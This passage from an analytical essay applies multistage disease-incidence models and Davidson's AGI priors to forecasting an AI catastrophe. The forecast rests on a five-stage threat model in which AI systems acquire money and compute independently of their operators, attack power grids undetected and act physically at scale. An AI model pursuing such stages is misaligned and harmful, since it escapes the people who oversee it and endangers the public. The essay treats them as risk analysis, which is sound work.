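The two powers add up, and joining the stages contributes one more. With constant rates both powers are zero, so every extra stage raises the exponent by exactly one, as in the original model. In general, a chain of m stages with powers p₁ to pₘ gives the same exponent as k constant-rate stages whenever

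m + p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ = k.

A curve that seems to show six constant-rate stages could therefore come from three stages whose rates each rise in proportion to time. It could also come from two stages whose rates rise as the square of time, or from three stages where one rate is constant, one rises in proportion to time and one rises as the square of time. Rates in AI development could easily rise in these ways.

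The ambiguity is worst in the early part of the curve, and Webster notes that the exact distributions are less ambiguous. For example, if the mean total time is ten years in both cases, the standard deviation is 4.1 years for six constant-rate stages and 3.0 years for three stages with proportionally rising rates. A long list of catastrophe dates could distinguish the two.

The originators of the model soon produced a more radical alternative. Armitage and Doll (1957), in *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis*, called their own earlier hypothesis unsatisfactory, because no direct experimental evidence suggested more than two stages. In the new model, a first change makes a cell multiply slightly faster than its neighbours, and the second change can then strike any of its descendants. If N cells are exposed, p₁ and p₂ are the rates of the two changes per cell, and the altered cells multiply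 at rate g, the incidence at age t is approximately

Np₁p₂(e^(gt) − 1)/g.

This approximation holds until the incidence nears its upper limit, where the curve flattens. When Armitage and Doll fitted the full formula to deaths from cancers of the stomach, intestines, rectum and pancreas, the best values of g averaged 0.13 a year. At that rate, the altered cells double about every five years. The steepest stretches of the fitted curves had overall slopes of about 5.5 to 6. The curves fitted the data no worse than straight lines did, so two stages with growth in between explained the deaths as well as six or seven stages without growth.

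Better data have narrowed the choice but have not settled it. Brouwer, Meza and Eisenberg (2017), in *Parameter estimation for multistage clonal expansion models from cancer incidence data*, fitted versions with two, three and four stages, each including a growing population of altered cells, to registry records of pancreatic cancer in American men from 1973 to 2012. The three curves largely overlap when plotted, but the four-stage version scored clearly better on a standard statistical measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Even so, only the product of the rates of the steps before the growth phase could be estimated, so a fast step followed by a slow one would fit the data as well as two moderate ones.

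The number of stages can sometimes be recovered if enough else is known. *Heterogeneity in multistage carcinogenesis and mixture modeling* shows that in one multistage model, incidence data uniquely determine the number of mutations needed to start the growth phase, along with three combinations of the rates. The proof assumes that the model has the right structure, with constant rates and a single growth phase, so it offers no guarantee when the structure is unknown.

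### The dispute over ALS

A recent argument about amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a nerve disease that some researchers describe as multi-step, shows how hard it is in practice to infer the number of stages. In *Analysis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis as a multistep process*, Al-Chalabi, Calvo and colleagues (2014) collected 6,274 cases from registers in England, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Scotland, covering about 34 million people. They followed the 1954 method and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of incidence against the logarithm of age, for ages 25 to 74. The overall slope was 4.8, or about five, which in this model means six steps. The line accounted for 99% of the variation, and the slopes for the separate registers ranged from 4.5 to 5.1.

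Al-Chalabi and colleagues ran the same analysis on multiple sclerosis in the Canadian province of Manitoba and did not get a straight line, so the method doesn't find stages in every disease. They also said their six-step result was not proof. Six steps in a row could produce the same curve, but so could one step in each of six neighbouring cells if the disease then spread.

Genetics offered a more independent test. People born with a mutation that causes ALS should have fewer steps left, so their group should show a shallower slope. Al-Chalabi and colleagues suggested that a mutation replacing one step would lower the slope from five to four. Chiò, Mazzini and colleagues (2018) checked this in *The multistep hypothesis of ALS revisited*, using data from 1,077 genetically tested Italian patients. The slope for the whole population was 4.65. Among the 74 patients with mutations in the gene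 *C9orf72* it was 2.22, which implies three steps, and Irish data gave a similar result. For the gene *SOD1* the slope implied two steps, though only 20 patients carried such a mutation. The slopes moved in the predicted direction, which supports the idea. However, a single inherited mutation had to replace three or four steps rather than one, and the only reason to think it did was the slope itself.

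The counts also vary between kinds of ALS. *Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis established as a multistep process across phenotypes* (Ziser, van Eijk and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 2,650 Australian patients and found an overall slope of 3.7, or roughly five steps. The slope was 5.1 for disease that begins in the muscles of speech and swallowing, and 2.7 for disease that begins in the arms. Ziser and colleagues took this to mean that different forms of ALS need different numbers of steps. Perhaps they do, but if researchers can turn any slope into a number of steps, they can't use the slope to test whether there are steps at all.

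Foffani and colleagues compared power-law and exponential curves for ALS because the multi-step theory could fail this test. If the disease needs a chain of constant-rate steps, a power law should fit the incidence at younger ages better than an exponential, which has the same number of adjustable parameters. An exponential is a straight line when incidence is plotted on a logarithmic scale and age on a linear one.

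Foffani and colleagues used three datasets. The first was the 2014 data, pooled across the five registers. The second, with 19,187 cases, combined all the studies published between late 2014 and early 2020 that supported the multi-step theory. The third came from a systematic review of research up to July 2016. They read the points off published graphs, checked them against the original results, and restricted the main comparison to ages below 60, where incidence accelerates with age, as it must for either curve to fit. In the results below, R² is the share of the variation that a straight-line fit explains, and the Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under the exponential than under the power law.

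| Data | R², power law | R², exponential | Bayes factor for the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 registers | 0.979 | 0.993 | 8.7 |
| Multi-step studies, 2014–2020 | 0.918 | 0.930 | 43.5 |
| Systematic review | 0.776 | 0.800 | about 23,000 |

The small gaps in R² are about the size to expect when someone fits a power law to exponential data. Foffani and colleagues also fitted a flexible family of curves in which one number, x, is 0 for a power law and 1 for an exponential. The best values of x were 1.1, 1.0 and 1.2 for the ALS datasets and 0.4 for the 1954 cancer data, a control that favoured the power law in the main test. A value of 0.4 is nearer to a power law than to an exponential but not especially close to either.

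This is good evidence against the constant-rate model of ALS, though weaker than the largest Bayes factor suggests. The three datasets are not independent, since the second includes the first. The age limit also leaves out many patients, because the average age at onset in the 2014 registers was between 62 and 66. Foffani and colleagues argue that including older people would unfairly help the power law, and that the exponential fit better anyway until the upper age limit reached 67, 65 and 72 in the three datasets. An exponential curve also does not rule out every kind of stage. The two-stage model of 1957 produces a nearly exponential curve over much of its range, with a growth rate of 0.13 a year for cancer, close to the rate of about 0.12 that Foffani and colleagues fitted for ALS. Their result counts against a chain of rare, constant-rate steps, which is the version of the model in which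 the slope can be used to count the stages.

No direct reply to these statistics seems to have appeared, but Foffani had earlier made the same argument about Parkinson's disease, and Le Heron, MacAskill and Myall (2022) answered it in *Reply to: "An Exponential Rather Than Multistep Model of Parkinson's Disease Pathogenesis"*. They objected that Foffani's analysis stopped at age 75. Over the full age range, and allowing for uncertainty in the data, they obtained a Bayes factor of 0.98, which favours neither curve. They agreed that a good fit is not enough to make a model credible, but thought the models should be compared by how much they explain, and that their multistep model better explained findings such as the lower incidence of Parkinson's in women.

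In *Exploring the ALS Multistep Model*, Eisen (2026) cites the ALS reanalysis but defends the multi-step theory mainly as a useful way to organise what researchers know about the disease. Eisen accepts that nobody has observed the steps and suggests that the stepwise and continuous accounts may be compatible. In Eisen's version, the middle steps are broad biological transitions that occur in no set order and reinforce one another. This may well describe ALS better, but it drops the assumptions that the steps are discrete, independent and in a fixed order, and the count of six steps depended on those assumptions.

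### No catastrophes to count

Armitage later wrote, in a passage that Foffani and colleagues quote, that "theories of quite disparate types provide good fits to the same data", so the choice between them has to depend partly on biological plausibility and partly on whether a theory can explain new data. Cancer researchers had both kinds of evidence. *Modeling tumor evolutionary dynamics* describes how Isaac Berenblum and Philippe Shubik used animal experiments in the 1940s to separate an "initiation" stage from a "promotion" stage, in which a different chemical stimulates the tumour's growth. Brouwer and colleagues mention that a two-step model of retinoblastoma, a cancer of the eye, predicted a tumour-suppressing gene before anyone had found it.

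There are no AI catastrophes to plot against time, so researchers can't estimate the number of stages from a slope, even unreliably. They can still study mechanisms, for example by testing whether a system that lacks one capability can reach the next, or whether an attack on a simulated power grid needs skills that current systems don't have. Such work might show that a proposed stage is unnecessary, or that the list of stages omits something an attack needs. It is much harder to show that the list is complete, because the absence of a catastrophe is consistent with any number of overlooked stages.

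Time without a catastrophe is the only direct evidence that accumulates, and it does little to determine k. After five years without a catastrophe, the forecaster who gave a 10% weight to two stages and 90% to five would lower the weight on two stages to 3.5%. That outcome has a 29% chance under the two-stage chain and an 89% chance under the five-stage chain, so it favours five stages by a factor of about three. Distinguishing five stages from six would take even longer. Ten years without a catastrophe would favour six by a factor of only 1.4, and that calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the stage rates and when the first stage began.

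## How many stages are complete, and when did the clock start?

Years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence of how many stages a chain has or how close it is to finishing. Checking which stages are complete is a much better way to judge how close it is. Someone who knows only that the baseline chain is five years old and unfinished should put the chance of catastrophe in the next five years at 51%. Learning that no stage is complete lowers that chance to 11%, while learning that four are complete raises it to 92%.

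### What completed stages add

Because the stage rates are constant, a five-stage chain with three stages complete behaves exactly like a new two-stage chain. If m stages are left, the chance that all of them finish within the next t years is 1 − e^(−λt) × S, where S is the sum of the first m terms in the brackets of the earlier formula.

Over five years λt is 2.5, and e^(−2.5) is 0.082. With one stage left the bracket contains only the 1, so the chance is 1 − 0.082, or 92%. With two left it contains 1 + 2.5, and the chance is 1 − 0.082 × 3.5, or 71%. The other cases work the same way:

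| Stages complete | Sum in the brackets | Chance of finishing within five years | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.86 | 11% | 10 years |
| 1 | 9.23 | 24% | 8 years |
| 2 | 6.63 | 46% | 6 years |
| 3 | 3.5 | 71% | 4 years |
| 4 | 1 | 92% | 2 years |

This calculation does not depend on the age of the chain. With three stages complete, the chance is 71% whether they took one year or thirty. The time already spent on the fourth stage makes no difference either, because an exponential wait is memoryless.

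A chain's age helps predict when it will finish only if we can't see how many stages are complete. The baseline chain has an 89.1% chance of being unfinished at year 5 and a 44.0% chance of being unfinished at year 10. A chain that is unfinished at year 5 therefore has a 44.0/89.1, or 49%, chance of still being unfinished at year 10, and a 51% chance of finishing by then. The table gives the same answer. An unfinished chain at year 5 has a 9% chance of having no stages complete, 23% for one, 29% for two, 24% for three and 15% for four, and weighting the table's five-year chances by these figures also gives 51%.

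Without a count of completed stages, the forecast also depends on when the clock started, which is hard to say for AI. If the baseline chain started today, the chance of finishing within the next five years is 11%. If the chain is still unfinished, the chance is 27% if it started two years ago and 70% if it started ten years ago. A forecaster who knew that exactly three stages were complete would give 71% in all three cases.

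The start date also has to be plausible given the rates. AI research is usually dated from 1956, but if the baseline chain had started then, the chance that it would still be unfinished seventy years later would be about one in 23 billion. A 1956 start is therefore plausible only if the stages are much slower than the baseline assumes.

### Davidson's forecast from elapsed time

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) is the closest AI precedent for this kind of forecast. It estimates when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, defining AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AGI is not a catastrophe, but estimating its date from a long run of failures poses the same problem.

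Davidson deliberately ignored nearly everything about how AI works. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since received only yearly figures on the resources going into AI research and the news that nobody had built AGI yet.

The simplest answer uses Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating the chance of an event from its record so far. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and before any evidence it considers every value of that chance from 0 to 100% equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). Davidson counted 64 failed years up to the end of 2020, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance of failing in all sixteen years up to 2036 was

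65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

or about 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejected this figure. Laplace's rule, applied in 1956 with yearly trials, would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving in the first ten. With monthly trials, the ten-year chance rises to 99%.

The remedy was to choose the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success in the first year of trying, instead of accepting Laplace's 50%. If that probability is 1/N, then after n failures the chance on the next trial is 1/(N + n) in Davidson's usual version. Multiplying the chances of failure together as before gives the chance of at least one success in the next m trials:

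m / (N − 1 + n + m).

Davidson's central value for N was 300, so the chance of AGI by 2036 came to 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%.

Another setting controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty years pass without success. In the usual version, the yearly chance falls to 1/150. A forecaster who was very sure of the original figure might lower it only to 1/105, and one who thought AGI would prove either very easy or very hard might lower it to 1/600. Davidson found both updates unreasonable.

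Davidson based the value of 1/300 on comparisons with other technologies and problems. Eleven successes of ambitious research fields had a median completion time of 75 years. The rarity of technologies that transform work and society suggested a first-trial probability below 1/130, and the record of notable mathematical conjectures suggested about 1/170. Davidson called all of these arguments fairly weak and preferred a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. Raising the value from the bottom of that range to the top raises the 2036 figure from 1.5% to 8.9%, a larger change than most of the other choices produce.

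The start date, for instance, matters less than one might expect. Davidson's main alternative to 1956 was 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable for a very large project. Here is the chance of AGI by 2036, given none by the end of 2020:

| First-trial probability | Clock starts in 2000 | Clock starts in 1956 | Clock starts in 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|
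| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 0.23% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 0.22% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 0.22% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.20% |

The start date affects the formula only through n. Adding 44 failed years to a denominator of about 1,000 hardly changes it, so the date matters mainly to people who thought AGI would be fairly easy. The last column is based on the idea that humans have always been trying to automate their work. Davidson considered it misleading, because far less technological progress happened in a year of the Bronze Age than happens in a year today. Weighting each year by a measure of progress, such as economic growth, raises the figure for a first-trial probability of 1/300 back to about 3%.

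The central estimate was 4% when trials were counted by calendar year, 8% when they were counted by growth in researchers, and 15% when they were counted by growth in computing power. Davidson combined all three kinds of trial and reserved some probability for AGI being impossible, which gave 8% by 2036, with a low estimate of 1% and a high estimate of 18%.

### Why ten steps barely changed the forecast

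A model with a single yearly chance of success implies that AGI was more likely to arrive in 1957 than in any later year, which is absurd. Davidson therefore tried two versions in which AGI requires several achievements.

In the conjunctive version, researchers have to reach several independent goals, in any order. Davidson kept the chance of AGI within the first 100 years of research at about 25%, so that only the timing would change. With two goals, each must have about a 50% chance of being reached within 100 years, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. The chance of reaching both in the first year is about one in 10,000, compared with one in 300 for the single-goal version. Yet the chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020, rises slightly, from 4.2% to 5.4%. With a hundred goals it is 6.9%. It rises because early success is less likely while the 100-year total stays at 25%, so more of the probability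 falls in later decades, including the years from 2020 to 2036.

The sequential version is closer to the Armitage-Doll model. Its steps must happen one after another, with at most one completed each year. Davidson simulated it because it has no convenient formula. With ten steps, AGI is very unlikely for several decades, but after about fifty years the yearly chance of AGI overtakes that of the one-step version, and the two then stay within a factor of about two.

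The nine extra steps make so little difference because Davidson updated only on the absence of AGI, and not on how many steps were complete. By 2020 there had been enough time for most of the steps to happen, so there might have been only one left.

The Erlang formula shows the same effect. With suitable rates, a one-stage chain and a chain of ten equal stages both have a 25% chance of finishing within 100 years. In the first 20 years, the one-stage chain has a 5.6% chance of finishing, while the ten-stage chain has a chance of about one in 190,000. But if neither has finished after 64 years, the one-stage chain has a 4.5% chance of finishing in the next 16 years, and the ten-stage chain has a 6.9% chance.

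That 6.9% is an average over very different situations. The chance of a catastrophe within sixteen years is below one in a million if no stage is complete, 0.9% if five are, and 71% if nine are. There is about a 10% chance that eight or nine of the ten stages are already complete, and this possibility accounts for about 70% of the average. Anyone who could find out how many stages are complete would use the figure for that number instead.

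Davidson listed this limitation as a weakness of the method, which excludes evidence about how close AGI is. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a short explanation of the report, also notes that the framework makes little sense when people know what fraction of the work is complete. For example, the calendar-year version treats six years of rapid progress only as six more failures. With 70 failed years by the end of 2026, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 10/379, or 2.6%.

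The 8% is therefore a historical figure, and even in 2021 it was not meant to include everything known. The median date for AGI in Davidson's full distribution was after 2100. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that extrapolates from test results, described a median of about three years as plausible. The gap isn't purely a change of opinion, because Davidson's estimate is a prior that ignores the state of the technology, while the post relies on a recent trend. Still, much of the gap comes from looking at which capabilities exist.

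### When past milestones reveal nothing about difficulty

The durations of completed stages may be of little help in estimating the stage rates. Hard steps that all happen to fit into a short window tend to be evenly spaced, as mentioned earlier, so we can infer almost nothing about their difficulty from how long they took. For example, if the first stage took one year and the second took three, that would be little evidence that the second was harder.

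Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, an essay on why the universe looks lifeless, illustrates this with a lock-picker who has one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The lock-picker nearly always runs out of time. In the rare cases where all five locks open within the hour, the average times are as follows:

| Lock | Usual average time | Average time when all five open within the hour |
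|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 2 | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 | 100 hours | 14 minutes |

On average about 14 minutes are left over at the end, too.

The proof of the even spacing is short:

1. The density for a step that takes time tᵢ is λᵢe^(−λᵢtᵢ). If the step is very slow compared with the window, λᵢtᵢ is close to zero and the density is nearly λᵢ, whatever tᵢ is.
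2. The joint density for all the steps is therefore close to the product of their rates, which is the same for every combination of durations that fits into the window.
3. Restricting attention to the cases where everything fits means dividing by the total probability of those cases. That probability contains the same product of rates, so the rates cancel.
4. All combinations that fit are then equally likely. With n steps and a leftover period, the window T has n + 1 parts that are statistically alike, and each lasts T/(n + 1) on average.

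Easy steps don't follow this rule. They take about their usual time, which leaves less of the window for the hard steps. The hard steps aren't spaced perfectly evenly either, because their individual durations still vary widely around the shared average.

Brandon Carter used the idea to estimate how many hard steps led to intelligent life. In Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, step r of n comes on average at a fraction r/(n + 1) of the window, so the last step comes at n/(n + 1). In 1983 Carter thought that humans had appeared about halfway through the Earth's ten billion habitable years. The formula gives one half for a single step, so Carter proposed one or two. Later climate research suggested that only about one billion habitable years remain out of six, which puts humans five sixths of the way through. Carter then raised the estimate to between four and eight steps,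 with five or six fitting best.

Estimates of this kind are very loose. Hanson and colleagues compare two periods that should each equal the average time between hard steps. The 1.1 billion years that remain for complex life imply about four hard steps on Earth, while the 0.4 billion years before life first appeared imply about twelve.

Even spacing may not require hard steps. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) examined five popular candidates for hard steps, including the origin of life, complex cells and animals. The gaps between them averaged 0.84 billion years, and the longest was only two or three times the shortest, much as Carter's theory predicts. But they argue that each step may have followed fairly quickly once the environment permitted it, for example when the air contained enough oxygen for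 animals. The timing would then reflect slow changes in the planet rather than the difficulty of the steps.

Hanson's *Life Without Hard Steps?* concedes that any one of the transitions could have waited for suitable conditions, but objects that this doesn't explain why the gaps between transitions are also close to the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. The objection is reasonable, but with so few gaps, and only rough agreement among them, a coincidence is plausible.

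The basic result does not depend on constant rates. Hanson's *New Hard Steps Results* reports that the statistician David Aldous extended it to branching paths and to steps whose chance of success starts near zero and rises in proportion to time. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, however, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall found that unlikely transitions may come sooner when they included catastrophes that can undo a completed step.

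For AI, the result is a problem only if the milestones were very slow compared with the time available and entered the sample because they all happened. The two-year stages of the baseline chain are too fast to meet the first condition. Among stages that finish within a five-year window, those with a two-year average last 1.6 years on average, those with a twenty-year average last 2.4 years, and those with a two-hundred-year average last 2.5 years. With many examples, durations can therefore distinguish an easy stage from a hard one, but not a hard stage from one ten times harder.

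The second condition depends partly on how people choose their evidence. Nobody could observe a planet on which their own ancestors had failed to evolve, so Carter's sample contains only successes. AI researchers would have existed whether or not AI systems had learned to program, and they can count the goals they missed. An analyst would reintroduce the selection effect by listing the stages in hindsight and including only capabilities that have already arrived, or by studying AI because it advanced while other ambitious technologies did not.

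Counting the time spent on unfinished stages avoids this problem. If all stages have the same constant rate, the best estimate of that rate is the number of completed stages divided by the total time spent on completed and unfinished ones. For example, if two stages took four years in total and a third has been under way for two years, the estimate is 2/6, or 0.33 a year. But even where past milestones are informative, a handful of them isn't enough to estimate the rate precisely. With two completions, as here, a 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 1.05 a year, which corresponds to an average wait of about one to seventeen years.

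### The five stages in late 2026

Counting completed stages avoids much of this trouble, if people can agree on the count. The first stage of the baseline chain, weeks of useful work without supervision, is the easiest to measure. The usual measure is the time horizon developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

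*METR Time Horizons* calculates that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, up from about threefold a year before 2024, but predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR (2026) reported in January that even its updated set of tests contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, and that it was working on harder ones. When a model passes nearly every task, the tests show that its horizon is long but cannot show whether it has reached several weeks.

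In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reported a similar result for a narrower skill, solving problems without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of probably between 15 and 40 minutes, which was again near the limit of what the test could measure. The same researchers, using data up to April 2026, had expected about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. This is striking evidence of rapid progress, but a system that works for weeks can write notes and check its results, so we can infer little from the test about whether the first stage is complete.

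The answer also depends on how reliable the work has to be. Time horizons use a 50% success rate, and few employers would leave a worker unsupervised for two weeks at that rate. Suppose a system has a constant chance per hour of making a mistake that ruins the task. To have a 90% chance of completing 80 hours of work, it would need a 50% horizon of about 526 hours, or thirteen working weeks. If horizons grow tenfold a year, systems would reach this standard about ten months after they had a 50% chance of completing the same work. If horizons grow threefold a year, the gap would be about twenty months. Leading systems have clearly made much of the progress needed to complete the first stage, but these tests don't establish that they have completed it by either standard.

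The second stage requires AI systems to carry out most AI research. METR chose its tasks to capture the skills needed for research and software engineering, so the same results are partial evidence for this stage too. AI systems already write code and run experiments, but a research project is a long series of connected tasks. If a project has ten parts and a system completes each 90% of the time, it finishes the whole project without help only 35% of the time. People may therefore still have to step in on most projects even when systems score highly on separate tasks.

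Time-horizon tests reveal much less about the other three stages, where it is easy to mistake a component for the whole:

- **Money and computing power.** An AI agent that completes paid freelance work has shown that it can produce something people will buy. The third stage requires more than that, since the agent must acquire and keep resources independently of the people who run it. If a person owns the account, finds the clients and can switch the agent off, the stage is only partly complete.
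- **Cyberattack.** AI systems can find and exploit some software flaws. Disabling a power grid also takes access to its control systems, knowledge of the physical equipment, and the ability to stay undetected while operators respond. Success against a test network with weak defences is evidence for the first part of this.
- **Physical action.** Robots work in factories and warehouses, mostly in settings that people have arranged for them. Acting on a large scale would also require AI systems to direct the building, supply and repair of the machines, and no score on a software task measures that.

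On a strict reading, the evidence does not establish that any of the five stages is complete. A looser reading would count the first, and perhaps the second. With the baseline rates, which are only illustrative, the chance that the chain finishes within five years is 11% if no stages are complete, 24% if one is, and 46% if two are. This fourfold range comes entirely from disagreement about what has already happened. A forecaster who gave the three cases weights of 50%, 40% and 10% would estimate about 20%.

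We can count progress within a half-complete stage by splitting the stage into steps. If the first stage consists of two one-year steps and the first step is done, the chance of finishing the whole chain within five years is 16%, which is between the figures for no completed stages and one completed stage.

These differences shrink if all the stages are under way at once and can finish in any order. The five-year chance is then 65% with no stages complete, 71% with one and 77% with two. Whether later stages have to wait for earlier ones therefore affects the forecast much more than whether the first stage is complete.

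## What happens when the stage rates change

In the baseline chain, every stage has the same rate, 0.5 a year. In AI development, the rates could change in two ways. Completing one stage might speed up the next, as when AI systems that can do AI research help build their successors. Or all the stages might speed up over time as developers get more money and computing power, whether or not any stage is complete. The exact formulas already cover the first case, but the second breaks the assumption that a stage's chance of completion doesn't depend on the date.

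### When each stage speeds up the next

Suppose the first stage keeps its rate of 0.5 a year and each later stage has a rate 1.5 times that of the stage before. The average waits are 2, 1.33, 0.89, 0.59 and 0.40 years, and the average total falls from 10 years to 5.2. Each rate is still constant during its stage, so the total has the hypoexponential distribution described earlier. The chance of completing the chain by year 5 is 55%, compared with 11% for the baseline. By year 10 it is 94%, compared with 56%.

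This kind of acceleration also shortens the warning. Once the first stage is complete, the other four take 3.2 years on average, compared with eight in the baseline chain. A government that waited until the third stage was complete before acting would have about one year left on average, instead of four.

The number of stages matters much less here than in the earlier forecasts. Each wait is a third shorter than the last, so ten stages would take 5.9 years on average, and the average would never exceed six years, however many stages there were. The idea of an intelligence explosion is based on the same arithmetic.

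Later stages might also be harder than earlier ones. If each stage were 1.5 times as hard as the last and got no help from it, the average waits would lengthen to 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 and 10.1 years, for a total of about 26 years. If the help and the added difficulty were equally strong, they would cancel out and leave the baseline chain. Automated research would plausibly help with the fourth stage, cyberattack skill, but it is less clear that the help would outweigh the extra difficulty of the fifth, large-scale physical action.

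### When every rate changes with the calendar

The constant-rate solution treats the five waits as independent and multiplies their Laplace transforms. Webster points out that this fails if conditions change over time. If the rates rise over time, a wait that begins in 2030 will probably be shorter than if it had begun in 2027, so its length depends on how long the earlier waits took.

There is a simple remedy if all the rates change by the same factor. Call that factor a(t), so that a stage with a starting rate of λ has a rate of λ·a(t) at time t. Its chance of finishing in a short interval dt is λ·a(t)·dt. Now define a new clock,

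τ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ a(s) ds,

which runs fast when the rates are high and slowly when they are low. Since a(t)·dt is the amount by which this clock advances, the stage's chance of finishing is λ·dτ, and the rate per unit of τ is constant again. This rescaled clock is operational time. The Erlang formula still works with τ in place of t.

For example, suppose the baseline rates start at 0.5 a year and double every two years, so that a(s) = 2^(s/2). The chance of finishing by year 5 takes three steps:

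1. The integral gives τ(5) = (2/ln 2)(2^2.5 − 1) = 13.4. Five calendar years therefore contain as much progress as 13.4 years at the starting rates.
2. Multiplying by 0.5 gives λτ = 6.72, compared with 2.5 in the baseline.
3. The sum in the brackets of the Erlang formula is 165.7, and e^(−6.72) is 0.00121. Their product is 0.20, which leaves an 80% chance that all five stages are complete.

The table compares this with three other cases:

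| Stage rates | By year 1 | By year 5 | By year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.5 a year | 0.02% | 11% | 56% |
| Start at 0.5 and double every two years | 0.04% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Constant at 0.25 a year | under 0.001% | 0.9% | 11% |
| Start at 0.5 and halve every two years | 0.008% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

With doubling, the chain has an even chance of finishing within 4.2 years instead of 9.3. But the risk in the first year is tiny in every row, so a first year without a catastrophe would barely help to show which row applies.

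If the rates halve every two years, total operational time never exceeds 2.9 years, so the chain has only a 1.6% chance of ever finishing. An eventual catastrophe is certain with constant rates, but it becomes unlikely when they fall quickly enough, even if nothing ever blocks a stage completely.

### Which years matter for which stage

In 1954, Armitage and Doll considered a cause, such as smoking, that might vary over a lifetime but affect only one of the seven changes. No single rescaling of time would then work for all seven. They kept their short formula and replaced the varying rate with its weighted average over the person's life.

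The weights depend on the position of the change in the sequence. Suppose change number s happens at age t₀, and the cancer appears at age t. The s − 1 earlier changes must fit into the time before t₀, and the changes between s and the seventh must fit into the time after it. The chance of fitting n rare changes into a period grows as the nth power of its length, so for the first six changes the weight is proportional to

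t₀^(s−1) · (t − t₀)^(6−s).

The weight for the first change is highest at birth and falls quickly. The weight for the second change peaks a fifth of the way through life, the weight for the third peaks two fifths of the way through, and the weight for the sixth peaks at the end. Only the present rate counts for the seventh change.

Armitage and Doll used these weights to explain some odd observations. Among workers with bladder cancer caused by industrial chemicals, the time from first exposure to tumour did not depend on how long the exposure lasted. This makes sense if the chemicals caused the first change, because the first few years of exposure would then matter most. Deaths from cancer of the cervix stopped rising with age after about 60. That could happen if whatever caused the sixth change disappeared, leaving a fixed number of cells in which the seventh could occur.

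The formula for the weights assumes that each change is rare, so it does not apply directly to the baseline chain, but the exact model shows the same pattern. Doubling the rate of the first stage during the first two years raises the chance of finishing by year 5 from 11% to 15%. Doubling it during the last two of the five years leaves the chance at 11%, because a chain still in its first stage after three years has almost no time to complete the other four. For the fifth stage, doubling the rate in the last two years raises the chance to 15%, while doubling it in the first two leaves it at 11%.

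A boom in robotics funding would have little effect on the near-term risk if the world were still in the first stage and the stages had to occur in a strict order. General figures on AI investment don't measure this effect, which depends on which stages the money speeds up and whether they have begun.

Changing rates also make it harder to infer the number of stages from the shape of the hazard curve. In the usual approximation, the hazard of a chain with m stages grows as time to the power m − 1. Webster added a term proportional to calendar time to each stage rate and found that the hazard then had additional terms with powers from m to 2m − 1. With five stages, the usual power is 4 and the additional terms have powers from 5 to 9.

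The exponent of 9 can be derived using operational time, τ. If all the rates grow in proportion to t, then τ grows as t². The hazard grows as τ⁴ multiplied by the rate at which τ increases, which is t⁸ × t, or t⁹. Five stages with rates that grow this way can therefore produce the same pattern of hazard as ten stages with constant rates. If the rates fall with time, the hazard can rise more slowly or even fall.

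### How fast computing power is growing

Computing power is the most measurable influence on AI's stage rates. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as developers rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

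Other measures have grown at different speeds. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, except the long-run training figure, which comes from a summary of Epoch AI's main findings.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity added each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Total computing capacity, latest year | 2.6× | 8.7 months |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3× | 7.6 months |
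| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4× | 6 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6× | 5.5 months |
| Computing used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5 months |

Better methods add to the effect of more chips. Algorithmic efficiency is the performance developers get from a given amount of computing. Its growth is harder to measure than chip sales, and the available figures often include other factors. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level chosen. Cheaper chips account for part of that fall, and the range is too wide to give a multi-stage model a single growth rate.

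Even if computing power could be measured perfectly, its effect on the stage rates would still be uncertain. Each stage's rate might be proportional to the computing power available. If so, 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power would raise every rate 2.5-fold a year, and the baseline chain would have an even chance of finishing within about two and a half years.

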